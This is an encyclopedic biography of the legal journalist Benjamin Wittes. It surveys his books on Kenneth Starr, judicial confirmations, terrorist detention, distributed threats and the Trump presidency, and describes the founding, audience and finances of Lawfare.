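# Benjamin Wittes: legal journalist, author and editor in chief of Lawfare

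## From Legal Times to the Washington Post and Brookings

Benjamin Wittes (born in Boston in 1969) is an American legal journalist who writes mostly about the courts, the Justice Department and national security law. Lawfare's *Benjamin Wittes* page lists him as editor in chief of Lawfare, the online publication on law and national security that he co-founded in 2010, and as a senior fellow in Governance Studies at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. On 2 December 2026 he appeared as editor in chief on the Lawfare podcast episode *The Right Way to Impeach Pete Hegseth* (2026), where he and two colleagues discussed how a Democratic Congress could best make the case for removing the defense secretary.

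Wittes became a legal journalist without a law degree. His Brookings biography lists his education as Oberlin College, class of 1990. He then worked as a reporter and news editor at Legal Times, a newspaper for lawyers, covering the Justice Department and the federal regulatory agencies. In 1997 he joined the editorial page of the Washington Post, where he specialized in legal affairs until 2006. He joked in a 2005 book chapter, *Judicial Baby-Splitting and the Failure of the Political Branches*, that he had never been to law school and lacked the accent to pass for a country lawyer. He claimed instead the perspective of a reporter who had followed the chapter's cases almost from the day they were filed and had talked at length with officials in all three branches of government and with the prisoners' lawyers.

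Wittes was a Guest Scholar at Brookings in early June 2007, according to Anderson (2007), in *Benjamin Wittes on counterterrorism policy in Policy Review*, and Zeringue (2007), in *What is Benjamin Wittes reading?* By November, when he published *A Legal Framework for Detaining Terrorists* (Wittes, 2007) with the lawyer Mark Gitenstein, he was "fellow and research director in public law", so his regular appointment began between those dates. He was a senior fellow by 26 June 2009, the date of *Designing Detention* (Wittes, 2009), a model law he drafted with Colleen Peppard. He also sat on a task force on national security and law at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford.

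### Signed and unsigned work

Wittes wrote editorials for the Washington Post from 1997 to 2006. The members of an editorial board agree on a position and one of them drafts the piece, which runs unsigned because it gives the paper's opinion. The editorials are therefore an unreliable guide to his own views. A reader of one about a prosecutor or judge can't tell whether Wittes wrote it, or whether he argued the other side in the meeting.

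People attribute the paper's views to him anyway. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books said that an indictment of President Clinton by the prosecutor Kenneth Starr would have brought vilification from "Wittes and his editorial page". The reviewer was guessing at Wittes's views from his employer. Wittes's signed work is better evidence, and it includes two books, a 2004 article in The Atlantic about the Justice Department's internal struggle over American citizens held as enemy fighters, and the 2005 chapter.

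### *Starr: A Reassessment*

The independent counsel law, which has since expired, allowed a prosecutor outside the Justice Department's normal control to investigate senior officials. In 1994 Starr, a former appeals court judge who had never been a prosecutor, became responsible for investigating Whitewater, an Arkansas land venture involving Bill and Hillary Clinton. He was well regarded in Washington, and Herrington (2002), in *A Second Draft of History*, remembered a Legal Times headline from the early 1990s that read "Starr: Affable, Well-Liked." Attorney General Janet Reno then gave Starr more to investigate, including the White House Travel Office and FBI files affairs in 1996 and, in January 1998, whether Clinton had lied about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. Starr's report to Congress led to Clinton's impeachment. By the time Starr stepped down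 in 1999, most writers saw him as either a saint or a demon.

Wittes thought neither was likely. He interviewed Starr for about ten hours and concluded that Starr was a decent man who had run a deeply flawed investigation because he misunderstood the job. On the conventional reading of the law, an independent counsel has the same role the attorney general would have in an ordinary case. He gathers evidence and decides whether to bring charges, and his job ends there. Starr believed Congress had given him a larger duty, to find out the whole truth and report it. Wittes called this the "truth commission" reading.

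The two readings lead to different decisions when a lead looks interesting but is unlikely to end in a conviction. An ordinary prosecutor can drop it, while Starr felt bound to go on. Wittes told Hilden (2002), in *An Interview with Benjamin Wittes, Author of Starr*, that this lengthened the investigation, led to many of the steps that people called excessive, and left no obvious place to stop when the subject became a young woman's sex life. Isikoff, the reporter who had discovered the secret Lewinsky inquiry, agreed in his favorable review, *Starr's war*, that Starr let investigations linger long after they could have produced successful cases.

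Wittes argued that Starr should instead have secured Lewinsky's testimony quickly, then Clinton's, and then made his charging decisions. Starr would still have had to refer the matter to Congress, but he could have done so months earlier and without a long narrative, and elected politicians would then have had to decide how much they wanted to know. Wittes also faulted Starr for spending months asking Clinton to testify voluntarily, and said he would have subpoenaed Clinton at once.

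Hilden pressed Wittes on whether Starr's misreading was honest. Starr had always thought the law a danger to the separation of powers, so Hilden asked why he took the job and then chose the reading that made the law most dangerous. Wittes defended Starr's decision to take the job, since the Supreme Court had upheld the law by seven votes to one and Congress had reenacted it in 1994. He said that he himself opposed the death penalty but would serve on a capital jury, because otherwise only people with too few doubts would sit on them. He had much less to say in defense of Starr's choice of reading, which he called "positively passive-aggressive" and "a great mystery". He believed Starr had acted in good faith because Starr seemed sincere and people who knew him vouched for him, but he admitted that Starr's critics had no reason to accept that. The testimony of Paul Rosenzweig, a prosecutor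 on Starr's staff, is stronger evidence. He wrote that the office had debated both readings, and that Starr had made his choice well before anyone there had heard of Lewinsky. If so, Starr did not invent the theory to catch Clinton in an affair.

The Claremont reviewer, by contrast, criticized Wittes in defense of Starr, arguing that a prosecutor cannot do justice without first finding the truth. The reviewer also considered the limits that Wittes found in the law illusory, because Reno had asked for the wider jurisdiction, a panel of judges had authorized it, and the courts upheld Starr's methods in the vast majority of challenges.

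Wittes's interview with Hilden contains a good reply to the question about truth. A grand jury investigation exists to decide on punishment, so a prosecutor needs only as much truth as that decision requires. If Congress wants the full story, it can use its own committees or set up a special commission, as the government did after President Kennedy's assassination. The point about Reno and the judges is harder to dismiss. Wittes himself said that the Justice Department got on well with Starr until 1998 and thought the extra referrals sensible, so other people caused some of the sprawl. But a ruling that Starr could look into the Travel Office did not require him to pursue every thread to the end, and Wittes was criticizing that supposed obligation. Wittes (2018) kept to his thesis in *A Starr Report*, written after he had talked with Starr at Brookings, again describing a man who saw himself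 as "a kind of truth commissioner".

### *Confirmation Wars*

In the 2006 book, Wittes again takes a fight that each side blames on the other's wickedness and looks for a cause in how people understand their institutions. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms or rejects them, usually after the nominee has testified before the Judiciary Committee. By 2006 confirmation took longer than it once had, especially for the lower courts, where a falling share of nominees were confirmed. Supreme Court confirmations had also become nasty.

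Wittes dated the change to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. From then on, he argued, judges took on far more questions of social policy, above all abortion, and senators responded by demanding more say over who became a judge. Democrats and Republicans blamed each other for the change, but the Hoover Institution, announcing the book, stressed that the process had worsened whichever party held the White House or the Senate. If one party's bad behavior were the main cause, the process should have improved when that party lost power.

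He saw no full cure and proposed two ways to manage the conflict. The first was to end, or at least limit, live testimony by nominees. He wrote that senators learned "virtually nothing" from it and that it pushed nominees to choose between promising how they would vote in cases and risking rejection. He argued that the Senate would never give up the spectacle, so the president should refuse to send nominees to testify, with the chief justice's public backing. The second was to accept hard bargaining before a nomination. A Senate majority could insist on consultation, or even refuse anyone who was not on a list it had approved in advance.

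*Confirmation Wars*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, was friendly but expressed doubt about whether dropping the hearings was right or politically possible. The doubt about political feasibility was sound, since every justice the Senate confirmed from Sonia Sotomayor in 2009 to Ketanji Brown Jackson in 2022 had testified in person.

Edward Whelan, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute, made a more damaging case in the Washington Examiner's *Justices on Trial*. He liked much of the book but thought "institutional" was the wrong word for what Wittes described. He argued that senators defending the Senate against the courts would work together across party lines and stand up for federal statutes whatever the policy at stake, but that they actually fight for judges who will deliver the results they want. He also thought that Wittes's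 insistence on treating the parties alike had hidden a difference between them. The Senate confirmed Bill Clinton's two Supreme Court nominees by wide margins, Ruth Bader Ginsburg by 96 votes to 3 and Stephen Breyer by 87 to 9. Among George W. Bush's nominees, John Roberts drew 22 votes against and Samuel Alito drew 42.

Wittes had answered this in passing in the book, arguing that an opposition party won't fight a nominee who is as close to its views as it can hope to get. Whelan found this argument feeble, and asked how Roberts was any further from what Democrats could reasonably expect. But he also confirmed that Clinton had cleared Ginsburg and Breyer with leading Republicans, including Senator Orrin Hatch, for whom Whelan then worked. That helps Wittes, who was recommending roughly the same process of consultation before the nomination and a quiet confirmation after it. Whelan replied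 that this works only when the senators consulted are willing to defer, and that if Democrats had held a majority in 2005, they would never have put Roberts or Alito on a list.

Four nominations are too few to settle which of them was right about the parties. Whelan has the stronger argument about the word "institutional", because growing judicial power explains why the seats became worth fighting over but doesn't explain who fights whom without partisanship.

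### Detention after 11 September 2001

Wittes next wrote about counterterrorism law, an area in which he thought Congress had done too little. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to war against al Qaeda and the Taliban, and from 2002 the military held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba on land that the United States leases indefinitely. The Bush administration maintained that American courts had no jurisdiction over foreigners held there.

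A government has two familiar ways to lock up an enemy. Under criminal law, it must charge him, give him a lawyer and convict him. Under the laws of war, an army may hold enemy soldiers without charge until the fighting ends, to keep them off the battlefield. This is a form of preventive detention, which means holding a person because he is thought dangerous, not to punish him for a crime. American law also permits it outside war, for instance when a court commits a mentally ill person who is dangerous to others.

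Al Qaeda suspects fit badly into either category. They wear no uniform, so the military may have the wrong man. Nobody will sign a peace treaty with them, so detention "until the fighting ends" could last for life. Much of the evidence against them would be inadmissible at trial. The prisoners fought their detention mainly through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a judge to make the jailer justify holding him.

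The Supreme Court ruled on three such cases on 28 June 2004. *Hamdi* concerned an American citizen, born in Louisiana and captured in Afghanistan, whom the military was holding based on a page-and-a-half statement by a midlevel official. The controlling opinion allowed the president to detain a citizen as an enemy combatant, but required that the detainee be told the grounds and given a fair chance to rebut them before a neutral decision-maker. In *Rasul* the justices held, by six to three, that federal courts could hear habeas petitions from Guantánamo. In *Padilla*, the case of a citizen arrested inside the United States, they did not decide whether the detention was lawful, because his lawyers had filed in the wrong court.

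Newspapers called this a defeat for Bush, but Wittes thought, in the 2005 chapter, that the justices had left nearly every central question open. *Checks and Balances in Wartime*, a Michigan Law Review article, took a similar view. *Rasul* let a prisoner bring his case to court but did not settle whether he had any rights that a judge could enforce. Two judges of the same Washington court gave opposite answers within two weeks of each other in January 2005.

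Wittes spread the blame widely in the essay version that the Hoover Institution published. He thought it was reasonable to want to detain enemy fighters. In his view, Bush's "original sin" was to claim the power alone when Congress would have given him almost anything he asked for. Congress was happy to be left out, so nobody considered options that a court could not invent, such as a system modeled on civil commitment. Human rights groups, he wrote, had asked for rules under which no one could fight a war. This criticism is the weakest part of the essay because, as he conceded, it blends several groups' arguments into a position that perhaps none of them held.

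He also argued that if Bush had gone to Congress first, the Supreme Court's deference would have been "very nearly absolute". Gitenstein and Wittes (2007), in *A Legal Framework for Detaining Terrorists*, counted two rounds of legislation by late 2007, when about 320 men remained at Guantánamo. Yet in June 2008 the Court ruled against the government again in *Boumediene v. Bush*, holding by five votes to four that the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus despite Congress's attempt to take it away. Dorf (2008), in *Did the Supreme Court Violate or Vindicate the Constitution*, reported conservatives' complaints that the justices had failed to defer to Congress and the president. Wittes could fairly say that these statutes came late and weren't the ones he had wanted, but the Court's deference to them was far from absolute.

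Days before that ruling, Wittes (2008), in *Prepared Statement of Benjamin Wittes*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee why he thought criminal trials could not replace detention. Military prosecutors hoped to try at most 80 prisoners, and others had already been cleared to leave. That left roughly 100 whom the military would neither release nor charge, though Wittes admitted that outsiders could only guess at the true number because the files were secret. His example was Mohamed al Kahtani, an alleged conspirator in the September 11 attacks whom interrogators had treated so brutally that a trial might be impossible. Without some power to detain him outside the criminal law, the government would probably have to release him.

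*Boumediene* established that a judge would hear a detainee's case, but left open what the government had to prove, what evidence it could use, and how often it had to prove its case again. In Ideastream Public Media's *Book Ponders How To End Detainees' Legal Limbo* (2008), Wittes complained that the justices kept telling the government "You can't do this" but never told it what it could do. He wanted Congress to write the rules, and had just published a book, *Law and the Long War*, proposing what they should be.

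## Books on terrorism, technology and the presidency

### *Law and the Long War*

Wittes presented the book at Brookings on 23 June 2008, eleven days after *Boumediene*, and invited Seth Waxman, the lawyer who had won that case, to criticize the book. Waxman had earlier argued the government's cases in the Supreme Court as solicitor general. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department and admired the book, was the other panelist. According to the event's transcript, Brookings Institution's *Law and the Long War* (2008), Wittes summarized his argument by saying that if American forces caught Osama bin Laden the next day, the country would have no agreed rules for detaining, interrogating or trying him.

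Wittes argued that Congress should write new rules for the conflict with al Qaeda. He thought the conflict was unlike anything the country had faced before, so rules borrowed from criminal law or the laws of war would often fit it badly, and the Constitution gives Congress the job of writing new law.

The Bush administration defended its detentions by calling the prisoners enemy combatants. Wittes thought the real reason for holding some of them was fear of what they would do if freed. That reason has little to do with belonging to an army and doesn't lapse when a war ends. An administration can explain this to Congress and ask for a suitable law, but if it acts alone, it has to defend the detentions in court under powers it already has.

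Wittes trusted judges to determine whether the government had detained the right man, but not to design the detention system, because they decide one case at a time and don't see the daily intelligence. During the argument in *Boumediene*, Justice Antonin Scalia and Waxman had discussed whether the Isle of Jersey was once British sovereign territory, which Wittes found a strange way to decide what to do with an Algerian captured in Bosnia. He also worried that a string of narrow defeats would teach an administration to ask what it could get away with instead of what a good system would look like. He compared this to an early date on which a hand creeps forward, gets smacked, and creeps forward again.

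He proposed that Congress require a federal court to approve a dangerous terrorist's preventive detention at the outset and supervise it for as long as it lasted, with more protection for the prisoner than *Boumediene* required. Under his proposals, trials would combine features of federal courts and of military commissions, the tribunals that Bush had set up at Guantánamo. The CIA could have its own interrogation rules, but it would have to write them into a manual that bound it by law, as the Army Field Manual already bound the military. He thought surveillance was the hardest subject, because Congress had passed the main wiretapping laws in 1968 and 1978 and technology had since undermined many of their assumptions.

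Congress eventually legislated on most of this, though seldom as he had hoped. In 2011 it affirmed the military's power to detain al Qaeda and Taliban fighters but created no detention court. In 2015 it bound the CIA to the Army's manual, a step he had advised against. He had expected the surveillance compromise of June 2008 to be "relatively short-lived", but Congress renewed its central provision in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

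Waxman praised the book but called its criticism of the courts "just dead wrong". He agreed that the president had overreached and that Congress had avoided the subject. But he argued that when a prisoner sued, judges had to answer the question in front of them, and that they would have overstepped by writing the detailed code that Wittes faulted them for not providing. Waxman also wished the book had looked at how Britain, Canada and Israel handle such detentions. *Wittes' Law and the Long War* (2008), a review in Opinio Juris, similarly criticizes Wittes for paying too little attention to international law.

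Wittes replied that he wanted more judicial review of detentions than the Court had ordered. He objected only to a system that emerged from "the dialogue that takes place between the Executive Branch and Seth". His reply shows that he was not hostile to the courts, but he also conceded most of Waxman's point by leaving the blame with the president and Congress. Vladeck (2009), in *The Long War, the Federal Courts, and the Necessity / Legality Paradox*, agreed with Wittes that early legislation would have prevented much of the confusion. But Vladeck thought the Supreme Court had shown restraint by turning away most terrorism cases, deciding the rest narrowly, and hinting to the other branches how to avoid a worse clash.

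Civil-liberties lawyers denied that a new system was needed. FindLaw's *Terrorism and Preventive Detention* argued that the government had tortured or "disappeared" some suspects when it should have arrested, investigated and prosecuted them, and expressed concern about preventive detention even as a way to close Guantánamo. At the launch Fred Hiatt, who ran the Washington Post's editorial page, suggested a compromise in which the laws of war would apply to men captured on battlefields in Afghanistan and Iraq, and criminal law to everyone else. Goldsmith responded with the familiar problems of unusable evidence and an enemy without uniforms, and added that some trials would expose secrets. Waxman thought nobody yet knew whether existing law was inadequate, because the government had hardly had to test it.

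Matthew Olsen, who led the new Obama administration's review of the 240 men then at Guantánamo, gave the results in PBS's *Politics Kept Guantanamo Open, Not National Security*. The reviewers approved 126 for transfer, referred 36 for possible prosecution and set aside the cases of 30 Yemenis until Yemen was more stable. They concluded that the government could neither prosecute nor transfer the other 48.

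Those 48 men are good evidence for Wittes's view that trials would not be enough, since this administration badly wanted to empty the prison. But he had guessed at about twice that number in his Senate testimony, and the government kept holding them under the laws of war, without the new statute he had called indispensable. The result was roughly Hiatt's compromise. The critics' case for trials held up even better. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, pleaded guilty in a federal court in 2011 and received a life sentence, while the military commission for the alleged September 11 plotters had still not begun its trial by 2025.

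### *Detention and Denial*

Sources date this short book to 2010 or 2011 because the Brookings Institution Press released it in the last days of December 2010 with a 2011 copyright. By then Obama had decided not to ask Congress for a detention law. In a Washington Post article excerpted by The Daily Signal, Wittes called that decision "a failure of leadership" and a nearly complete adoption of Bush's failed policies.

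In *Detention and Denial*, Wittes (2010) argued that Western governments had become so embarrassed by detention without trial that they hid it when they should have regulated it. He accused the Europeans of doing this in Afghanistan, where their troops either released captives or gave them to the Afghan authorities within 96 hours. European politicians then criticized the United States for holding prisoners whose detention made Europe safer. He thought the United States was now copying the Europeans. Of the nearly 800 men it had brought to Guantánamo, fewer than 180 remained by the summer of 2010, and it was relying more and more on Afghan and Iraqi jailers.

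His best example was Obama's promise to close Guantánamo while keeping the larger and less visible prison at Bagram, an American air base in Afghanistan. In *Obfuscation and Candor*, the February 2010 essay that grew into the book, Wittes pointed out that Guantánamo was by then the most open of the military's prisons. Hundreds of journalists and human rights workers had toured it, the prisoners met their lawyers, and federal judges supervised their detention. Bagram did not get comparable scrutiny, and in May 2010 a federal appeals court refused to extend habeas corpus to prisoners there.

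Wittes argued that a suspected al Qaeda member captured by American forces could make the government justify his detention to a judge if he was taken to Guantánamo, but not if he was taken to Bagram. Officials who want to avoid judicial review will therefore choose Bagram. They can also avoid holding him at all, by handing him to a local government with worse prisons or killing him with a drone. "Dead people don't file habeas lawsuits either", Wittes wrote. He thought this incentive to kill probably existed, but had no proof that officials were killing people they would once have captured. A very favorable reviewer, in Opinio Juris' *Ben Wittes' New Book, 'Detention and Denial'* (2011), was also careful, writing that the government had a policy against detention, which is not quite the same as a preference for killing.

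He proposed that the rules for prisoners depend on who they were rather than where they were held. Congress would write separate rules for criminal suspects, for fighters in an enemy force, and for terrorists who had features of both and whom the government held because they were extremely dangerous or knew a great deal. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the architect of the September 11 attacks, fitted all three descriptions, so officials would still have to choose how to treat him. But both they and the prisoner would at least know the rules that came with each choice.

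Critics called any such law un-American. In response, *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice* (Klein and Wittes, 2011) surveyed the preventive detention that American law already allows, including quarantine, detention before trial or deportation, and the confinement of sex offenders who have finished their sentences. Most of these laws require more than a claim that someone is dangerous. For example, to confine a mentally ill person, the government must prove both the illness and the danger. Klein and Wittes acknowledged that these laws do not show that the country should detain terrorists in the same way. The laws show only that doing so would not break with a firm tradition.

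The law professor Deborah Pearlstein (2012), in *Detention Debates*, found straw men in the book and complained that Wittes asserted disputed facts without evidence. Her better objection was that he described members of Congress as cowardly and irrational on this subject, then asked them to write the rules. She asked why they would do it better than the judges, who had at least been answering the questions.

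At the 2008 launch, Wittes said that Congress gains from doing nothing, because its members can share the credit if things go well and avoid the blame if they don't, so a president has to force them to act. In the book, he admitted that he saw no route to an honest debate before a new wave of captures, and that his plan was therefore something of an academic exercise.

Later events supported Pearlstein's view. After Republicans won the House in 2010, Congress actively took up detention and used its spending power to restrict, and later block, transfers out of Guantánamo. That fight was over where to hold detainees, a question Wittes had called marginal, and it rested on fears he had dismissed about bringing prisoners to the United States. The war against the Islamic State also brought the new wave of captures, but Kurdish-led forces in Syria held the roughly 10,000 fighters. Wittes had expected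 no such proxy to be ready at the start of the next conflict, and having one let American politicians put off the debate again.

### *The Future of Violence*

Wittes also edited *Legislating the War on Terror* (2009) and *Campaign 2012* (2012), and co-edited *Constitution 3.0* (2011) with Jeffrey Rosen. He and Kenneth Anderson wrote *Speaking the Law*, about the Obama administration's national security speeches. His next major book, written with Gabriella Blum, a professor of human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard, moved on from Guantánamo. Basic Books published it in March 2015.

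In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". Their model was computer crime, in which a person can write malicious software with ordinary tools, use it against a stranger on another continent, and be very hard to identify afterwards. They expected biotechnology and robotics to develop in the same way, as equipment and know-how became cheap. They called the result a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses", in contrast to one in which only states could do great harm at a distance.

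This matters for political theory because an old argument for having a state is that people surrender some of their liberty to a government, which in return protects them well enough to make the rest of their liberty worth having. Wittes and Blum argued that a government that can no longer do this will lose its legitimacy. It also can't restore the bargain by itself, because private companies own most of the networks that attackers use and damage. In *The Future of Violence*, a review for computer security specialists, Austin (2015) described more a range of options for governments and companies than a single plan, including the question of whether a state should be able to conscript private experts. Austin disagreed with many of the proposals but agreed with Wittes and Blum that neither side could manage alone.

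They also rejected the idea that citizens simply trade privacy to the government for safety. In an essay for the Wall Street Journal, Wittes and Blum (2015) imagined a spider in the shower that is really a tiny drone that a nosy neighbor steers from her iPhone 12. Here another citizen threatens privacy, and a government that watches drone traffic might protect it. The book has a chapter on Benjamin Franklin's line that people who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. Franklin wrote it in 1755 for the Pennsylvania assembly, which wanted to tax the Penn family's land to pay for frontier defense. The liberty he meant was a legislature's power to govern, which the assembly wanted to use to buy security.

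In *The Future of Violence*, a review of the book, Harper was unconvinced that any of this was so frightening. He began with a drone that hit two people at a parade in Marblehead, Massachusetts, after its owner lost control of it. The police described the owner as "very apologetic and embarrassed". Harper argued that most people are nice and do nice things with technology, that a greater capacity for evil doesn't automatically mean more evil, and that defenses improve too.

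The number of nice people is less reassuring with germs than with drones, because one person could start an epidemic, and a disease, unlike a drone, spreads by itself. Wittes and Blum claimed only that some individuals would misuse these powers, and they counted defenses as well as threats. But Harper was right that a list of capabilities is little guide to how often anyone will use them.

The record since 2015 is mixed. Apple released the iPhone 12 in 2020, but the spider has yet to appear, as has the deadlier one in the same essay, which a business rival sends to inject its victim with poison. The essay also imagined a graduate student secretly re-creating smallpox and walking through an airport to spread it. Nobody has done that, but in 2017 a University of Alberta team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail. Re-creating smallpox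 was therefore closer to possible than it may have sounded, although the team consisted of skilled virologists in a proper laboratory, not a lone anarchist.

Wittes and Blum's predictions were most accurate about computers. In 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. But even in cyberattacks, states kept a large lead over private groups. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, two of the most destructive attacks of the period, both in 2017. Technology has given more people the power to do harm, as Wittes and Blum predicted, but most of the worst harm still comes from organizations with money and staff.

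### *Unmaking the Presidency*

For most of his career, Wittes had asked Congress to give presidents clear powers, assuming they would use them in good faith. Donald Trump's first term made him examine that assumption. He wrote *Unmaking the Presidency* with Susan Hennessey, Lawfare's executive editor and a former lawyer at the National Security Agency. Hiatt interviewed them at the book's launch on 21 January 2020, according to the Brookings Institution's *Unmaking the Presidency* (2020). The Senate was debating the rules for Trump's first impeachment trial that day.

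Hennessey and Wittes compared two ideas of the presidency. The "traditional" presidency consists of the powers in the Constitution plus the customs that have grown up around them. It has changed much over two centuries, but the president is still supposed to act for the institution and swears an oath to do so. They called Trump's alternative the "expressive" presidency, according to New Books Network's *Unmaking the Presidency*. In a passage quoted in The American Interest's *Unmaking the Presidency* (2020), they wrote that Trump's version "elevates the expressive and personal dimensions of the office" above everything else.

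Law enforcement illustrates the difference. The Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch, which includes federal prosecutors, and no clause forbids him to demand that they charge a particular person. After Watergate, presidents of both parties accepted the custom of setting general priorities and leaving individual cases to the Justice Department. Trump treated the department as his own. In his first term he publicly called for Hillary Clinton's prosecution and fired the FBI director, James Comey, who said Trump had asked him for loyalty. A president who acts this way may break no statute, so defending the traditional office largely means defending customs.

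Air Mail's *Unmaking the Presidency* noted, in an amused tone, that Comey and Clinton both endorsed the book on its back cover. Comey is also a friend of Wittes's, so readers could reasonably expect a book arguing against Trump. A more interesting worry is that Wittes and his co-author may have given Trump too much credit. They said that behind his violations of custom lay "an actual vision of the presidency", but conceded in Lawfare's *We Wrote a Book* that he might be unable to articulate it. If so, perhaps he had no vision and was simply doing what he felt like. They answered that the same pattern appeared across many different powers. That is a fair reason to describe the pattern, whatever Trump was thinking, and it let them ask what would happen if a later president adopted it on purpose.

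Trump's second term has largely borne out what Hennessey and Wittes wrote about his personal use of law enforcement. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. That September he publicly urged his attorney general to act against Comey and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued him for fraud. Prosecutors indicted both within weeks. A judge threw out the two cases in November because the administration had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor who brought them.

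*Unmaking the Presidency* calls Trump's vision "inchoate", a word that fits less well now. In February 2025 he signed an order making his and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions binding on everyone who works in the executive branch. Lawyers wrote the order, and it rests on a worked-out theory of the presidency. The Supreme Court had already strengthened his position in July 2024, when it ruled that he was immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials. The book presents the conflict mainly as one between a man and a set of customs, but by 2025 Trump had a good deal of law on his side.

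Wittes and Susan Hennessey were unsure in 2020 whether later presidents would follow Trump's example, according to Harvard Law School's *New book looks at how Trump has remade the presidency*. Joe Biden, the only other president since then, provides mixed evidence. He followed tradition by letting his Justice Department prosecute his son Hunter, but he pardoned Hunter in December 2024.

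## Founding and editing Lawfare

From *Detention and Denial* onward, Wittes wrote his books while editing Lawfare. Wittes, a journalist, founded it on 1 September 2010 with two law professors who had worked on detention inside the government. Under George W. Bush, Jack Goldsmith had led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. There he withdrew some of the office's earlier opinions permitting harsh interrogation. Robert Chesney, of the University of Texas, had served on an Obama administration task force on detention policy.

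In *Welcome to Lawfare*, Wittes (2010) promised a shared outlet for short pieces on the "nebulous zone" where measures to protect the country meet its laws and courts. His list of subjects included Guantánamo habeas cases, targeted killing, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The name was an existing word for the use of law as a weapon of conflict. In a post quoted by The American Prospect, Goldsmith traced the word to a 2001 paper by Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer. Dunlap gave examples of weak enemies dishonestly invoking legal principles to constrain the United States. Wittes also used the word, in a sense he admitted was not the normal one, for the dispute among Americans over the law that governs their country's wars. The Prospect's writer thought that Dunlap's definition fitted the American government too, because Bush and Obama had both reinterpreted the law to suit the fight against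 terrorism. The writer argued that officials who treat law as part of a war strategy will give due process a low priority.

Neither professor was sure at first that blogging was worth doing. Goldsmith told Harvard Law School about a year later that he had thought it "less rigorous" than the scholarship he valued. Chesney came to think the issues moved too fast for law review articles to influence them. The early readers were mostly specialists. Paul Rosenzweig, the former Starr prosecutor, who had since worked at the Department of Homeland Security, called the readership "pretty small but pretty darn influential".

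### From blog to institution

Wittes said on Lawfare's fifteenth birthday that he had "only realized slowly that we were creating an institution". The Lawfare Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the site in cooperation with Brookings, was formed in 2014. A credit naming both organizations still appeared above *The Year That Was*, executive editor Orpett's introduction to a review of 2025. Wittes is the Institute's president, Goldsmith its secretary and Chesney its treasurer.

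Lawfare had received 6.2 million visits in 2020 by early September, according to *Lawfare Turns Ten* (Wittes, 2020). Its podcasts reached 1.4 million people a month, and more than 400 readers gave money monthly. When Wittes relaunched the site in June 2023, the main podcast had several times the site's traffic. *Welcome to Lawfare's Shiny New Website* (Wittes, 2023) described Lawfare as a "multimedia magazine". He also dropped the word "blog" from its web address, partly because some research databases excluded blogs. He acknowledged that the old site had gone several years without a working search function.

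The Institute's tax filing for 2024, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces, is a better guide to its condition than audience figures. The Institute had 17 employees that year, and Wittes worked a reported 30 hours a week for no pay.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants | $1,702,683 | $1,286,268 |
| Program revenue (all from podcasts in 2024) | $189,826 | $558,461 |
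| Total revenue | $1,900,130 | $1,854,596 |
| Expenses | $1,670,734 | $2,077,455 |
| Surplus or deficit | $229,396 | –$222,859 |

Podcast income nearly made up for the fall in donations, so the deficit came mostly from higher spending. At the end of 2024 the Institute had $832,542, but donors had restricted $715,000 of it to particular purposes. The remaining $117,542 would have covered about three weeks of expenses. The Institute's position was better than that figure suggests, because restricted money can still pay for work it plans to do anyway. The Knight Foundation, for example, gave $625,000 that year to expand the Institute's research.

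Grantable's *Lawfare Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $4.6 million in grants to the Institute between 2018 and 2024. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2.1 million of that. Brookings gave $50,000, but its larger contribution may be Wittes's time, since he holds a fellowship there and takes no salary from the Institute.

Patrick Cole, the managing director, promised in a later appeal that no funder influences editorial decisions. Outsiders can't check this, but they can see whether Lawfare's funding is becoming less concentrated. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2025) wrote that readers were supplying a growing share of the budget and that Lawfare did not rely on website advertising. The podcasts do carry advertisements, which paying supporters can avoid. In *There is still time*, Cole calculated that Lawfare would raise $250,000 if a third of its free newsletter subscribers on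 Substack gave $10 each, which implies about 75,000 free subscribers.

In the same anniversary column, Wittes wrote that Lawfare by then had a team of court reporters, a fellow in Kyiv, and more than 20 people at its Monday editorial meeting. He credited this to a habit of trying things and dropping most of them. He also recalled his friend Kenneth Anderson telling him that the site's value lay in speaking with a "voice of authority". He wrote that some of that authority came from its writers' scholarship or government experience, and some from reading documents and attending hearings that other journalists skipped.

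### Trump and the travel ban

Lawfare first reached a mass audience during Donald Trump's presidency. On 27 January 2017 Trump signed an order suspending the admission of refugees and barring visitors from seven mainly Muslim countries. Wittes immediately attacked it in an essay that blamed the order's incompetence on a failure to consult the agencies that had to carry it out. In *Travel Ban 1.0*, the law professor Michael Dorf (2018) described Wittes as generally hawkish on counterterrorism but praised the essay. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the ban, and on 9 February the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let the government resume it.

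Wittes responded the same day in Lawfare's *How to Read (and How Not to Read) Today's 9th Circuit Opinion*. He thought the court was right to leave the ban blocked, because there was no reason to throw the country into turmoil again while judges considered the merits. But he sharply criticized the opinion. The government relied mainly on a statute that lets the president suspend the entry of any foreigners whose arrival he finds detrimental to the country, and Wittes wrote that in 29 pages the judges "did not bother even to cite this statute".

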